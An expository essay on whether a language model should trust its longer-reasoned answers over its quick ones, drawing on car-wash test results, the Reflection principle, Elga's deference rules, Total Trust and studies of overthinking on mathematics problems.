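# When a model should defer to its own longer reasoning

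## What it means for a model to defer to its own longer reasoning

A large language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Most current models can either answer a question more or less straight away or first write out some reasoning, and the two procedures sometimes give different answers. Christopher Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried a range of chat apps on a question where this happens: a user's car is dirty, the car wash is 100 feet away, should the user walk or drive? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in exactly the same words. With reasoning on, all of them except GPT-5.4 recommended driving. (These were mostly single runs, in May 2026, so they tell us little about error rates. GPT-5.2 also got the question right without reasoning when Horrocks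 reached it through Microsoft's Copilot, with a longer prompt.)

Suppose a model's quick answer to a question, the one it would give with little or no reasoning, is "walk". Its longer-reasoned answer, the one it would give after more computation, may be different, and the model has no other information about that answer. How should the model respond?

If a model choosing between two options knew that longer reasoning would change its answer, it would already know the new answer and could skip the reasoning. Knowing that the answer may change is much weaker, and the model can't assume that a change would be an improvement. Hay, a specialist whom IBM quotes on this puzzle, is optimistic that the more tokens a model uses, the more likely it is to get the answer. But when Horrocks ran the question on DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning on in April 2026, the model reached "drive", then started treating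 the question as a riddle and finished with "walk".

### Three attitudes to the later answer

"Deferring" to longer reasoning can mean at least three things.

A model can expect its longer-reasoned answer to be more accurate. This is a claim about how often each answer is right, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give the bookkeeping for the case where a model revises an initial answer. Let $p$ be the share of initial answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong ones that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right ones that revision spoils. The change in accuracy is

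$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d,$$

so revision helps exactly when $p < r/(r+d)$. Say it repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. The threshold is then about 0.86. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains nine percentage points, and a model that starts at 90% loses one and a half, even though the reasoning is equally good in both cases. It just has fewer mistakes to repair in the second.

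A model can prefer to *act* on the longer-reasoned answer, but whether it should depends on more than accuracy. When Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash criticise and revise its own answers to 60 competition mathematics problems, it got 48 right, against 46 for a single attempt, and the cost per problem rose from about 5 cents to nearly 10. Whether the improvement justifies the extra cost depends on how much a right answer is worth. Mistakes also differ in how much damage they do. An agent that decides which files to delete might be right more often after longer reasoning and still do worse by acting on it, if its remaining mistakes destroy data and the quick answer's mistakes only leave unneeded files behind.

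A model can also move towards a forecast of its later answer now, without doing the reasoning. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models can make such forecasts. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options, let each model reason through every dilemma ten times, and averaged the probabilities of its choices. Then, without letting the model reason, they asked separately for its choice and for a prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were, so it could predict the outcome of its own reasoning to some extent.

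It's less clear that this is self-knowledge. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the request may simply produce a better-considered quick answer. The dilemmas also have no answer key, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the reasoned choices were better.

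A model can easily have one of these attitudes without the others. It might be confident that working through a long sum will improve its answer but have no idea whether the answer will go up or down, so it has no new answer to move towards. Or it might correctly predict that it will talk itself into the riddle reading and end at "walk", but following that prediction would be a mistake.

### What longer reasoning consists of

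Test-time compute is the computation a model spends while answering a question, rather than during training. Much of it goes into a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats the trace as a sequence of sentences between two markers, with the final answer after the second. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how to change the trace's length using the closing marker. Inserting the marker cuts the trace short and makes the model give its current best answer. Suppressing it and adding the word "Wait" prolongs the trace.

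Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily change a model's answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes traces in which the model defines the problem, breaks it down, and then reconsiders repeatedly before settling on an answer. The survey reports evidence that this reconsideration mostly confirms the answer the model already had.

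Controls for how long a model thinks became standard from late 2024. In September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the o1 model became more accurate with more thinking time, and in December OpenAI (2024) gave developers a parameter for how long the model thinks. Such controls are called effort settings. OpenAI's current guide lists levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none", so a quick answer from that model can only be a low-effort one.

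Anthropic's *Effort* guide describes the effort setting as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget, and adds that Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain by "high", with uneven gains above that. Within a setting, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model judges on each request whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. So models already judge the value of their own longer reasoning, and they have to do so before reasoning at length. That judgement can be wrong. On the car-wash question, xAI's Grok 4.3 thought for two seconds in its automatic mode and recommended walking. In the mode meant for hard problems, it thought for 23 seconds and answered correctly.

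A model can use more computation on a question in two ways. It can produce a single longer trace, where each step can build on the steps before it, or it can answer the question many times separately and combine the answers, for instance by majority vote. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam, OpenAI's o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 samples.

A vote doesn't make any individual attempt better, though. Suppose a question has two options and the attempts are independent. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Picking out a rare correct attempt by some other method also takes a lot of computation. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each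 new one often takes exponentially more computation. In a single long trace, a model can in principle avoid these problems by finding its own mistake, but it can also carry an early mistake all the way to the end.

### Credences and how to score them

So far, an answer has been either "walk" or "drive". To say how far a model should move towards a later opinion, we need credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (Fuchs and Schack, 2018) explains credences through betting. If you have credence 0.6 in a claim, you regard 60 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.

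A conditional probability $P(A \mid D)$ is the credence in $A$ supposing that $D$ holds. In betting terms, it's the fair price of a ticket on $A$ that is refunded if $D$ turns out to be false. When $P(D)$ isn't zero, it equals $P(A \text{ and } D)/P(D)$.

The Brier score measures how good someone's stated probabilities were. It is the average, over all the claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better. A stated 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it's false. A reasoner with credence $c$ gets the best expected score by stating $c$, and should then expect a score of $c(1-c)$.

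### Reflection and the martingale property

Write $P_{now}$ for a reasoner's present credences and $P_{later}$ for the ones it will have at some later time. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule connecting them, which Spohn, in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, restates: given that your credences tomorrow will be such and such, your conditional credences today should be the same. For a single claim $A$ and a number $q$,

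$$P_{now}(A \mid P_{later}(A) = q) = q.$$

Under this rule, called Reflection, you treat your later self as an expert. That is a bad idea if your later self will be drunk or brainwashed, and Spohn accepts that the rule holds only for changes you regard as improvements.

Fuchs and Schack give a betting argument for this kind of deference. Suppose a reasoner thinks there's an even chance that its later credence in $A$ will be 0.3, but its present credence in $A$, conditional on that, is 0.5. It will then pay 50 cents now for a ticket that pays a dollar if $A$ is true, with a refund if its later credence isn't 0.3. If the later credence is 0.3, it will sell the ticket for 30 cents, losing 20. It will also pay 5 cents now for a second ticket that pays 10 cents if the later credence is 0.3, since it considers that a fair price. In total, it loses 15 cents if the later credence is 0.3 and 5 cents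 if it isn't. The reasoner could have foreseen this loss from the start, even though each trade looked fair when it made it.

The martingale property follows quickly. By the ordinary rules of probability, a present credence is an average of conditional credences, weighted by how likely each condition is:

$$P_{now}(A) = \sum_q P_{now}(P_{later}(A)=q)\; P_{now}(A \mid P_{later}(A)=q).$$

By Reflection the last factor is just $q$, so

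$$P_{now}(A) = \sum_q P_{now}(P_{later}(A)=q)\; q.$$

The right-hand side is the expected value of the later credence. So if a reasoner thinks it is equally likely to end at 0.9 or 0.3, its credence now has to be $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. If its credence is currently 0.8, it expects that credence to fall by 0.2 on average, so it should lower it to 0.6 now.

The property rules out a predictable *average* change. A credence of 0.9 might have a 90% chance of rising to 1 and a 10% chance of falling to 0. It will probably rise, but the expected change is zero.

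This answers the opening question for a model that has reason to trust its longer reasoning in the way Reflection requires. Suppose it thinks there's a 70% chance that it will end up with credence 0.95 in "walk" and a 30% chance that it will end up at 0.05. Its credence now should be 0.68. If it has to answer immediately, it should still say "walk", but with much less confidence than 0.95. If it has time, it should probably keep thinking.

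Under Reflection, the reasoner at 0.6 also expects its later credence to be more accurate, even though it expects no net movement in either direction. If it stops at 0.6, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it continues, its expected score is 0.09 when it lands on 0.9 and 0.21 when it lands on 0.3, which averages to 0.15.

The martingale property alone doesn't guarantee that longer reasoning improves expected accuracy, because reasoning that merely adds noise can also satisfy it. Suppose the later credence is still 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, but independently of whether $A$ is true. Its average is still 0.6, so the martingale property holds, but its expected Brier score is now 0.33, which is worse than stopping.

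### New evidence and further computation

The natural example for Reflection is a later self who has seen more. A model that reasons for longer without tools hasn't seen anything new. It already has the question and whatever it learned in training, and what it can gain is consequences it hadn't worked out. (An agent that runs code or searches the web in between gets new observations as well.)

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, more or less separates the two in an experiment on the car-wash question. With a bare prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong in all 20 trials. Adding facts about the user's car, location and parking raised accuracy to 30%. Making the model go through fixed steps, with the task stated before the conclusion, raised it to 85%. Twenty trials is a small sample, and the steps changed what the model wrote about as well as how much it wrote.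 Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found something similar with 1,145 questions that each hide an impossibility behind distracting numbers. Models sometimes detected the impossibility but went along with the task anyway, and in those cases they often produced the relevant fact when asked without the distracting task.

Longer reasoning doesn't help when the model lacks the fact a question asks for. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a factual question on which the open model gpt-oss-20b, at higher reasoning effort, tentatively guessed a date, invented details to support it, and became more confident but was still wrong.

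Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for learning by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares two reasons for being unsure what a computer will output. The output may depend on a coin toss you haven't seen, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you haven't calculated. Thinking can settle only the second. Yet the laws of probability require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. A true statement about a digit of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. So a reasoner who obeys these laws must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and can't assign a probability of 0.5 until it has done the calculation.

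Fuchs and Schack give an example of what this leaves out. An experimenter records 4,000 zeros and ones from a device, in about equal numbers, having assumed beforehand that their order doesn't matter. Standard updating gives roughly even odds for the next bit. Then, without recording any more bits, the experimenter notices that the sequence is exactly the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and wants to bet at 0.99 that the next bit will be the next digit.

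The betting argument for Reflection does not depend on why the later price is different, but that is not enough to extend it from observation to pure thought. The derivation of the martingale property uses the laws of probability, and a reasoner with unfinished calculations breaks those laws. Spohn limits the principle to empirical claims and thinks the formal sciences need other methods. Garrabrant and colleagues developed one such method, a theory of credences in mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved.

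## Philosophers' test cases for trusting a future opinion

Van Fraassen gave two arguments for Reflection in his 1984 paper, *Belief and the Will*. One was a Dutch book argument, the kind of betting argument that Fuchs and Schack give. The other started from the idea that saying "I'm 80% sure it'll rain" is more like making a promise than reporting on your own mind, because it commits you to something. You can't sincerely promise something while announcing that you don't expect to stand by it, and he thought that distrusting your own later opinions undercuts your present ones in a similar way. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, argue that Reflection makes sense even if people who state credences are only describing themselves, and that comparing credences to promises doesn't explain it especially well.

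Reflection applies to any later credence, however you come to have it, and the best-known counterexamples rely on that. William Talbott and David Christensen both published some in 1991, and Elga retells one from each in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

Talbott's case is about forgetting. Joe had sushi for breakfast this morning and is confident that he did. He expects that in a year he will have forgotten and will doubt it. Under Reflection he should doubt it now, which is absurd.

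In Christensen's case, Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and sure that his driving is perfect. Under Reflection he should be sure now that he'll be fit to drive at midnight, and he obviously shouldn't be. (Another version has a drug that leaves people convinced they can fly.)

The betting argument also applies to Bob. Suppose his credence that he will be fit to drive at midnight is 0.2 now, before he has had a drink, and he is certain that it will be 0.95 at midnight. A bookmaker buys a ticket from him now for 20 cents that pays a dollar if he is fit to drive at midnight, then sells it back to him at midnight for 95 cents. Bob loses 75 cents whether or not he is fit to drive. He still shouldn't raise his credence to 0.95 now. He should leave his wallet and car keys with someone else. The bookmaker could make the same profit from two people who disagree, by buying the ticket from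 one and selling it to the other, and nobody would conclude that either of them was irrational. The loss shows that Bob's sober and drunk opinions conflict, but not which one is at fault.

In a reply to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) compared most of their cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would make him lose his reason. He also generalised his treatment of opinion and no longer relied on Dutch books to defend it. Green and Hitchcock think that on a proper reading of Reflection, it's still open whether the counterexamples succeed. To decide when to trust longer reasoning, we need to know which later selves are like Bob's. It doesn't matter much whether we say that he breaks Reflection or that Reflection doesn't apply to him.

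### Information and judgement

Elga points out that deferring completely to a weather forecaster means deferring both to her information and to her judgement, the way she forms opinions from that information. Either can fail without the other. In a year, Joe will have lost some information, but his judgement will be fine. At midnight, Bob may still know everything he knows now but draw silly conclusions from it.

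Lost information is fairly easy to correct for. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 5%, but she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Your credence shouldn't be 5%, and you shouldn't ignore her either. It should be what hers would be if she knew about the seeding. Elga treats a later self in the same way. Write $\rho$ for a full set of credences that your later self might have, and $X$ for whatever you know now and won't know then. Then

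$$P_{now}(A \mid P_{later} = \rho) = \rho(A \mid X).$$

If there is no such $X$, this is just Reflection. Joe's $X$ includes a vivid memory of the sushi. His later self would be confident about the sushi if it had that memory, so Joe should be confident now.

People can also lose track of time, which needs a separate correction. In another of Elga's examples, you are waiting for a train without a watch. You're 50% confident that it will ever come, and sure that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes you'll be unsure whether the hour is up, and your credence will have dropped to, say, 40%. (This figure assumes your sense of time alone leaves a one in three chance that the hour has passed: $0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3}$ divided by $0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5$ is 0.4.) You can predict this drop from the start, but it gives you no reason to lower your credence now. You should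 instead match what you'd believe after 55 minutes if you also knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

For a model that reasons in a single trace, losing information is usually the smaller concern, because the question stays available throughout. (An agent that works for hours and has to condense its earlier notes is more like Joe.) The bigger concern is whether the extra reasoning is more like a calculation or Bob's evening out.

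### Deferring by degrees

Elga thinks complete deference is almost never reasonable. You'll believe your forecaster if she is confident that it will snow tomorrow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, you'll conclude that she has gone crazy. You should conclude the same about yourself if you learn that you're going to believe it will rain eggplants. You also can't be certain that you are good at picking advisors.

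Elga's proposal for partial deference starts from a case where you and your advisor have reached different conclusions. On his view, your credence that she is right should equal the credence you had, before thinking the question through, that she would be right if the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these. If you thought it through long ago, you have to set that reasoning aside and ask how likely the rest of your beliefs make it that she would be right in such a disagreement.

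An example about horse races shows the reason for setting it aside. You and a friend judge the results of a long series of races by eye, and at first you consider yourselves equally good at it. Suppose that each time you disagree, you are 70% confident that you're right. After enough disagreements, you'll be very confident that you have the better record, and are therefore the better judge, without having checked a single result. Elga thinks that this is absurd, and that it would be equally absurd to give your own view less weight than your friend's. A model could make the same mistake about itself by siding with its longer-reasoned answer whenever that differed from its quick answer, and counting each difference as another mistake by the quick answer. It would then conclude that long reasoning was reliable without ever checking an answer key.

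Elga applies the same rule to disagreements with past and future selves, so we can apply it to a model's quick and longer-reasoned answers. Suppose, as before, that longer reasoning corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, and that each question has two options. If a model's quick answers are right 60% of the time, longer reasoning will change its answer from wrong to right on 12% of questions and from right to wrong on 3%, so the longer-reasoned answer is right in 80% of disagreements. If a model's quick answers are right 90% of the time, the shares are 3% and 4.5%, so the longer-reasoned answer is right in only 40% of disagreements. That model should keep its quick answer when it knows only that the two answers differ.

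Usually it will know more than that, and Elga's rule takes the circumstances into account. Suppose you and a friend each work out the equal shares of a restaurant bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. You may have thought beforehand that you were equally good at arithmetic, but you probably also thought that whoever got an absurd figure would be the one who had made a mistake.

Two selves that agree on most neighbouring questions should also give each other's opinions plenty of weight, but Elga thinks the ties between them become weak after a conversion or a scientific revolution. DeepSeek's R1 changed its answer on the car wash to "walk" after it started treating the question as a riddle. Someone who thinks it was an ordinary practical question has good grounds to discount the final answer, because it depends on mistaking the question for a riddle.

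Elga's rule doesn't provide the number to put into it, and he says he has no general method for rating forecasters, dentists or gossipy neighbours. For models, that number has to come from experiments.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Advisors can also doubt their own competence, which causes problems for Reflection even when the advisor is as good as possible. Let $P_{exp}$ stand for the expert's credences, whatever they are. Philosophers call an expert modest if it has some credence in a claim but isn't certain that $P_{exp}$ assigns the claim that credence.

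Deferring to "the expert" causes no problem if the term means your later self and that self knows its own credences. But you defer to a later self because it will have reasoned well. If "the expert" means the credences that good reasoning would lead to, a later self that reasons well but allows that it may have made a mistake isn't sure that it is the expert.

That kind of doubt can be reasonable. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, describes Bill, a perfectly rational airline pilot. Ground control warns him of a 99% chance that his air will soon be short of oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing anything wrong. By luck, his air stays normal, so his credences are still rational, but he should be unsure of that until ground control calls back. In a similar case from Christensen (2010), *Rational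 Reflection*, you are flying alone and have just calculated that you have enough fuel to reach an airstrip 50 miles further on. Then you notice that the altimeter reads 10,825 feet, high enough to impair your reasoning. Christensen thinks it would be grossly irrational to rely on your calculation, even if the altimeter is broken and the calculation was flawless.

Reflection rules out deferring to an expert who has any doubt about being the expert. Suppose that the expert's credences might be $\rho$, and let $A$ be the claim that they are. Given $A$, your credence in $A$ has to be 1. Reflection also requires it to equal $\rho(A)$, so $\rho(A) = 1$, which means the expert must be certain of being the expert.

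Elga's unmarked clock is an example of this. (He adapts it from Christensen, who adapts it from Timothy Williamson.) Here the expert is the set of credences that would be perfectly rational for you, given what you've seen. The clock has no markings on its face, and its minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. You glance at it when it reads 12:17. Your eyes aren't perfect, so suppose the right response is a credence of 33% in each of 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. Let $H$ be the claim that the time is one of those three. Your credence in $H$ should then be 99%. If the clock had read 12:18 instead, the right response would have been 33% in each of 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19, and so 66% in $H$. Your credence in $H$ should also have been 66% if the clock had read 12:16.

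Suppose you know all this about your eyesight. You think the time is probably 12:16 or 12:18, so you think 99% is probably higher than the ideal credence in $H$, and certainly not lower. Reflection requires you to average the credences that might be ideal, which would lower your credence to about 77%, but 99% was the right response. The problem is clearest if you suppose that the ideal credence in $H$ is 66%. Reflection says your credence on that supposition should also be 66%. But the ideal credence is 66% only if the time is 12:16 or 12:18, and $H$ is true at both times, so on that supposition you should be certain of $H$.

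Thinking that your credence is probably too high is normally a good reason to lower it. Christensen's Brayden, a staunch Republican, is 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. He then learns that he almost always becomes irrationally confident of unpleasant outcomes and never underestimates them, so he should become less confident. The clock case differs because a viewer who learned the ideal credence would also learn where the hand is, whereas Brayden would learn nothing more about the election if he learned that the ideal credence was 60%. A model that has learned it is overconfident on some kind of question is presumably in Brayden's position most of the time.

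*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* disputes this use of the clock, arguing that ideal agents make random errors but not systematic ones. We might develop the objection by supposing that your impressions scatter randomly around the true time. The ideal credences then depend on the impression you happened to get, so nobody can infer the time from them. But even if the objection succeeds against the clock, it does not affect the short proof. Anyone who wants to keep Reflection in its original form still has to explain why Bill should be certain that his oxygen is fine.

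### New Reflection and the expert who is always wrong

Elga keeps Bill's modesty and changes the principle. He borrows an idea from Ned Hall, who imagined a panel of people who might be the expert. Suppose you learn that Sherlock is the true expert. Sherlock himself wasn't sure of that, so you now know something that he didn't, and you shouldn't simply copy him. You should adopt the credences that he would have if he learned it too:

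$$P_{now}(A \mid P_{exp} = \rho) = \rho(A \mid P_{exp} = \rho).$$

This is New Reflection. It has the same form as the correction for seeding the clouds, with "Sherlock is the expert" as the extra information. It also gives the right answer about the clock. If the ideal credences are the ones that go with 12:18, you should adopt those credences updated on the information that they are ideal. Someone with that information would know that the time was 12:18 and would be certain of $H$.

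Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, accept that deference requires New Reflection but argue that it isn't enough. In their counterexample, you give two possibilities, $a$ and $b$, a credence of 0.5 each. The expert's credence in $a$ is 0.2 if $a$ is true and 0.8 if $b$ is true, so the expert always favours the false possibility. You still satisfy New Reflection, because if the expert learned that their own credence in $a$ was 0.2, they would become certain of $a$, and so would you if you learned it. But New Reflection constrains only what you think of the expert's opinions after this correction, and an expert placing a bet for you would use the uncorrected ones.

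The table compares this "anti-expert" with another expert from the same paper, who is also modest but leans the right way.

| | Anti-expert | Modest expert who leans the right way |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in $a$ if $a$ is true | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Credence in $a$ if $b$ is true | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Your credence in $a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the expert's credence in $a$, by your lights | 0.5 | 0.55 |
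| Result of letting the expert place a $1 bet at even odds | lose $1 | win $1 |

The fourth row matters for the martingale property, which requires that you expect no change on average from adopting the expert's credences. The anti-expert satisfies this exactly, even though its credences will certainly be worse than yours. The other expert violates it, since you can predict an average rise of 0.05, but its credences will certainly be better than yours. So a model that finds some predictable drift in its later credences may still do well to defer to them.

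### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues suggest that deferring to someone means being willing to give them power of attorney. That is, you would rather have them make your decisions, using their credences and your goals, than make them yourself. They then look for a principle about credences that matches this account of deference.

A case from Dorst's *Evidence* helps explain why the principle uses a minimum credence instead of an exact one. You know that the expert is either you or a colleague, Imani. She is certain that she's the expert, and you think it's 50-50. Suppose you learn that the expert's credence in "Imani is the expert" is exactly 0.5. Then the expert must be you, so your credence in Imani should drop to 0, and copying the expert's 0.5 would be a mistake. If you learn only that the expert's credence is *at least* 0.5, your credence should stay at 0.5, because that is true whoever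 the expert is. Learning an exact credence can be evidence against the claim because it rules out that the expert was more confident, which learning a minimum doesn't do.

Total Trust uses this idea for estimates of any quantity. Write $E_{now}(X)$ for your expected value of a quantity $X$ and $E_{exp}(X)$ for the expert's. Then you totally trust the expert if, for every $X$ and every number $t$,

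$$E_{now}(X \mid E_{exp}(X) \ge t) \ge t.$$

A credence in a claim is a special case, since it is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it's false.

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you would be willing to delegate every decision to them. One direction of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose you don't trust the expert about $X$, and your estimate of it is only 8 given that the expert's is at least 10. The expert must choose between $X$ dollars and a sure $9. If the expert's estimate never falls between 9 and 10, they will take $X$ just when that estimate is at least 10. (If it does fall there, a sure sum closer to $10 can be used instead.) You expect $X$ to bring in only $8 on average in those cases, so you'd rather take the $9 every time than let the expert choose. The converse takes longer to prove. Starting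 from any decision you'd rather keep for yourself, they construct a quantity about which you don't trust the expert.

The principle has to cover quantities as well as claims. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possibilities, to which you give credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, where you trust the expert about every claim, even conditional on any other claim. Suppose a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three possibilities. Whatever the expert's credences turn out to be, the expert will expect to gain at least 0.3 and will accept the gamble. You expect to lose 0.26, so you shouldn't delegate the decision, even though you trust the expert about every claim.

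Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you are on every proper score, meaning every score on which reasoners expect to do best by stating their real estimates. The Brier score is one example. The connection with delegation is easiest to see for a single claim. Levinstein had shown that a proper score can be treated as the average loss from relying on a credence when you don't yet know what odds you'll face, with different scores giving more weight to different odds. If you'd let someone bet for you whatever the odds, you should expect them to do at least as well as you on all these scores. If you'd refuse at some odds, you should expect them to do worse than you on a score that puts most of its weight on those odds.

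Dorst and colleagues show that a version of the betting argument survives. Suppose a bookmaker must offer the same menu of bets whatever your later credences turn out to be, and you can always decline to bet. The bookmaker can then guarantee a profit from your change of opinion only if you don't totally trust your later self. If the bookmaker can vary the price with your later credence, some changes that satisfy Total Trust also become exploitable, but Dorst and colleagues are inclined to think that this doesn't show any irrationality. On this account, a bookmaker can exploit Bob because he doesn't trust his midnight self, and he is right not to trust it.

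They also work out that your credences have to be an average of the sets of credences the expert might have. Each of those sets must in turn be an average of what it would become on learning that it was the expert's, and the other sets that it leaves open. The expert in the table who leans the right way meets this condition. If $a$ is true, this expert's 0.9 lies between the 1 it would become with that information and the 0.2 the expert would have had if $b$ were true. The anti-expert's 0.2 would have to lie between 1 and 0.8, and it doesn't. Loosely, a trustworthy modest expert has a hunch that points in the right direction and moderates it because it might be wrong. We'd want roughly the same from Bill the pilot, and from a model that has finished a long trace and moderates its confidence because long traces sometimes go wrong.

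### Trust on one question

The discussion so far has been about trusting someone on everything, which we rarely do. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you would trust your future self about how busy next month will be, but not about how many hours to work today. Similarly, a model might have good reason to trust its longer reasoning about algebra, but no good reason to trust it about what its user really wants.

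The local form of Total Trust covers only the question at issue. For a single claim $A$, it requires that for every $t$

$$P_{now}(A \mid P_{exp}(A) \ge t) \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad P_{now}(A \mid P_{exp}(A) \le t) \le t.$$

The equivalence with expected accuracy holds locally as well. So does the equivalence with delegation, at least for a single claim, because any decision that depends only on whether $A$ is true amounts to a bundle of bets on $A$ at different odds. (For questions with more possible answers, Dorst and colleagues had proved it in one direction only and conjectured the other.)

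If you trust an expert about everything and are sure that the expert isn't modest, meaning that they have no doubts about their own expertise, Total Trust reduces to Reflection. It doesn't if you trust the expert only on a particular question. For example, you can trust someone completely about rain without adopting their credence in rain, even if they aren't modest.

Suppose a weather forecaster, Alice, always has a credence of 1, 0.75, 0.25 or 0 in rain tomorrow. In the published version of this example, your own credence is 0.4. It would become 0.7 if you learned that hers was exactly 0.75, and 0.75 if you learned that hers was at least 0.75. The full distribution below is a reconstruction that fits those figures, but other distributions would fit them too.

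| Alice's credence in rain | Probability that she has it | Probability of rain in that case | Average gain if she bets for you at a price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 7/12 | 0.3 | 0 (she declines) |
| 0 | 7/60 | 0 | 0 (she declines) |

Someone offers you a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price of 0.5. On your own you would decline, since your credence is 0.4, and earn nothing. If you let Alice decide, she buys when her credence is 1 or 0.75, and you earn $0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.075$ on average. You should let her decide, even though she is overconfident when she says 75%. (She is overconfident at 25% too, in the other direction.)

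You should also let her decide at other prices, including ones where her overconfidence costs you money. At a price of 0.72, she buys when her credence is 0.75, which loses you 0.02 on average, but she also buys when her credence is 1, which gains you 0.28. Overall you gain 0.009 on average, compared with nothing if you decide for yourself. You would do better still by hearing her credence first and correcting it, because you would then decline at 0.75, buy at 1, and earn 0.014 on average. Expected Brier scores, where lower is better, give the same ranking: 0.24 for your present credence, about 0.177 for Alice's, and 0.175 for the one you'd have after hearing hers.

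So it can be right to leave a decision to a later self who is miscalibrated. For a longer-reasoned answer to be preferable to a quick one, its credences only have to be better to act on than the present ones, and they can be somewhat wrong at each level of confidence. But preferring to act on the later credences doesn't require moving towards them in advance. Alice's credence in rain averages about 0.383, slightly below your 0.4, and that gives you no reason to lower your own before you hear from her.

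Total Trust allows only limited overconfidence, and the limit depends on where the overconfidence is. One forecaster, based on another case from Dorst and colleagues, says 90% half the time, and then it rains 80% of the time. Otherwise he says 40%, and it never rains. His expected Brier score is 0.165, which is better than Alice's. But if the ticket costs 0.85, he'll buy it whenever he says 90%, and you'll lose 0.05 on average each time. Alice's overconfidence at 75% is harmless overall because she is sometimes more confident than that, and then she's right. This forecaster is never more confident than 90%, so nothing makes up for the losses.

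An expert who is overconfident when most certain generally shouldn't be deferred to on every decision, however good their average score. Suppose a model's long reasoning often ends at 99% confidence, and those answers are right 95% of the time. That may be a big improvement on its quick answers, and good enough for choosing between two ways to lay out a report. But suppose the question is whether some files are safe to delete, and a wrong deletion would do 50 times as much harm as a correct one would do good. Deleting them looks worthwhile at 99% confidence, but at 95% accuracy the expected result is a loss about one and a half times as large as the gain from a correct deletion.

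## Mathematics problems: does further reasoning lose correct answers?

Applying Elga's rule for weighing two conflicting answers requires knowing how often longer reasoning corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Mathematics problems are good for measuring both rates because their answers are known. An experimenter can interrupt an open model at any point in its reasoning, make it answer, and compare that answer with its final one. Three studies from 2026 did roughly this, and their results differ on how often a model abandons a right answer.

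Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, gave two open models with 32 billion parameters each, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, thinking budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait", and when it reached the budget, they ended its reasoning and took its answer. On 60 AIME problems, R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. The paper also reports that beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong answers outnumber changes from wrong to right.

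Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, let each model reason until it stopped on its own. Then they cut its trace at every line break and had the model answer from each partial trace, including an empty one. They call it harmful overthinking when a model gives the right answer at some cut but finishes with a wrong one, and verbose overthinking when the extra reasoning doesn't change a right answer. To measure the harm, they compared the model's normal accuracy with its accuracy if it always stopped at its first right answer. For Qwen3, an open language model, stopping there raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 58.3% to 91.7% and shortened the average trace from about 372 steps to 30.

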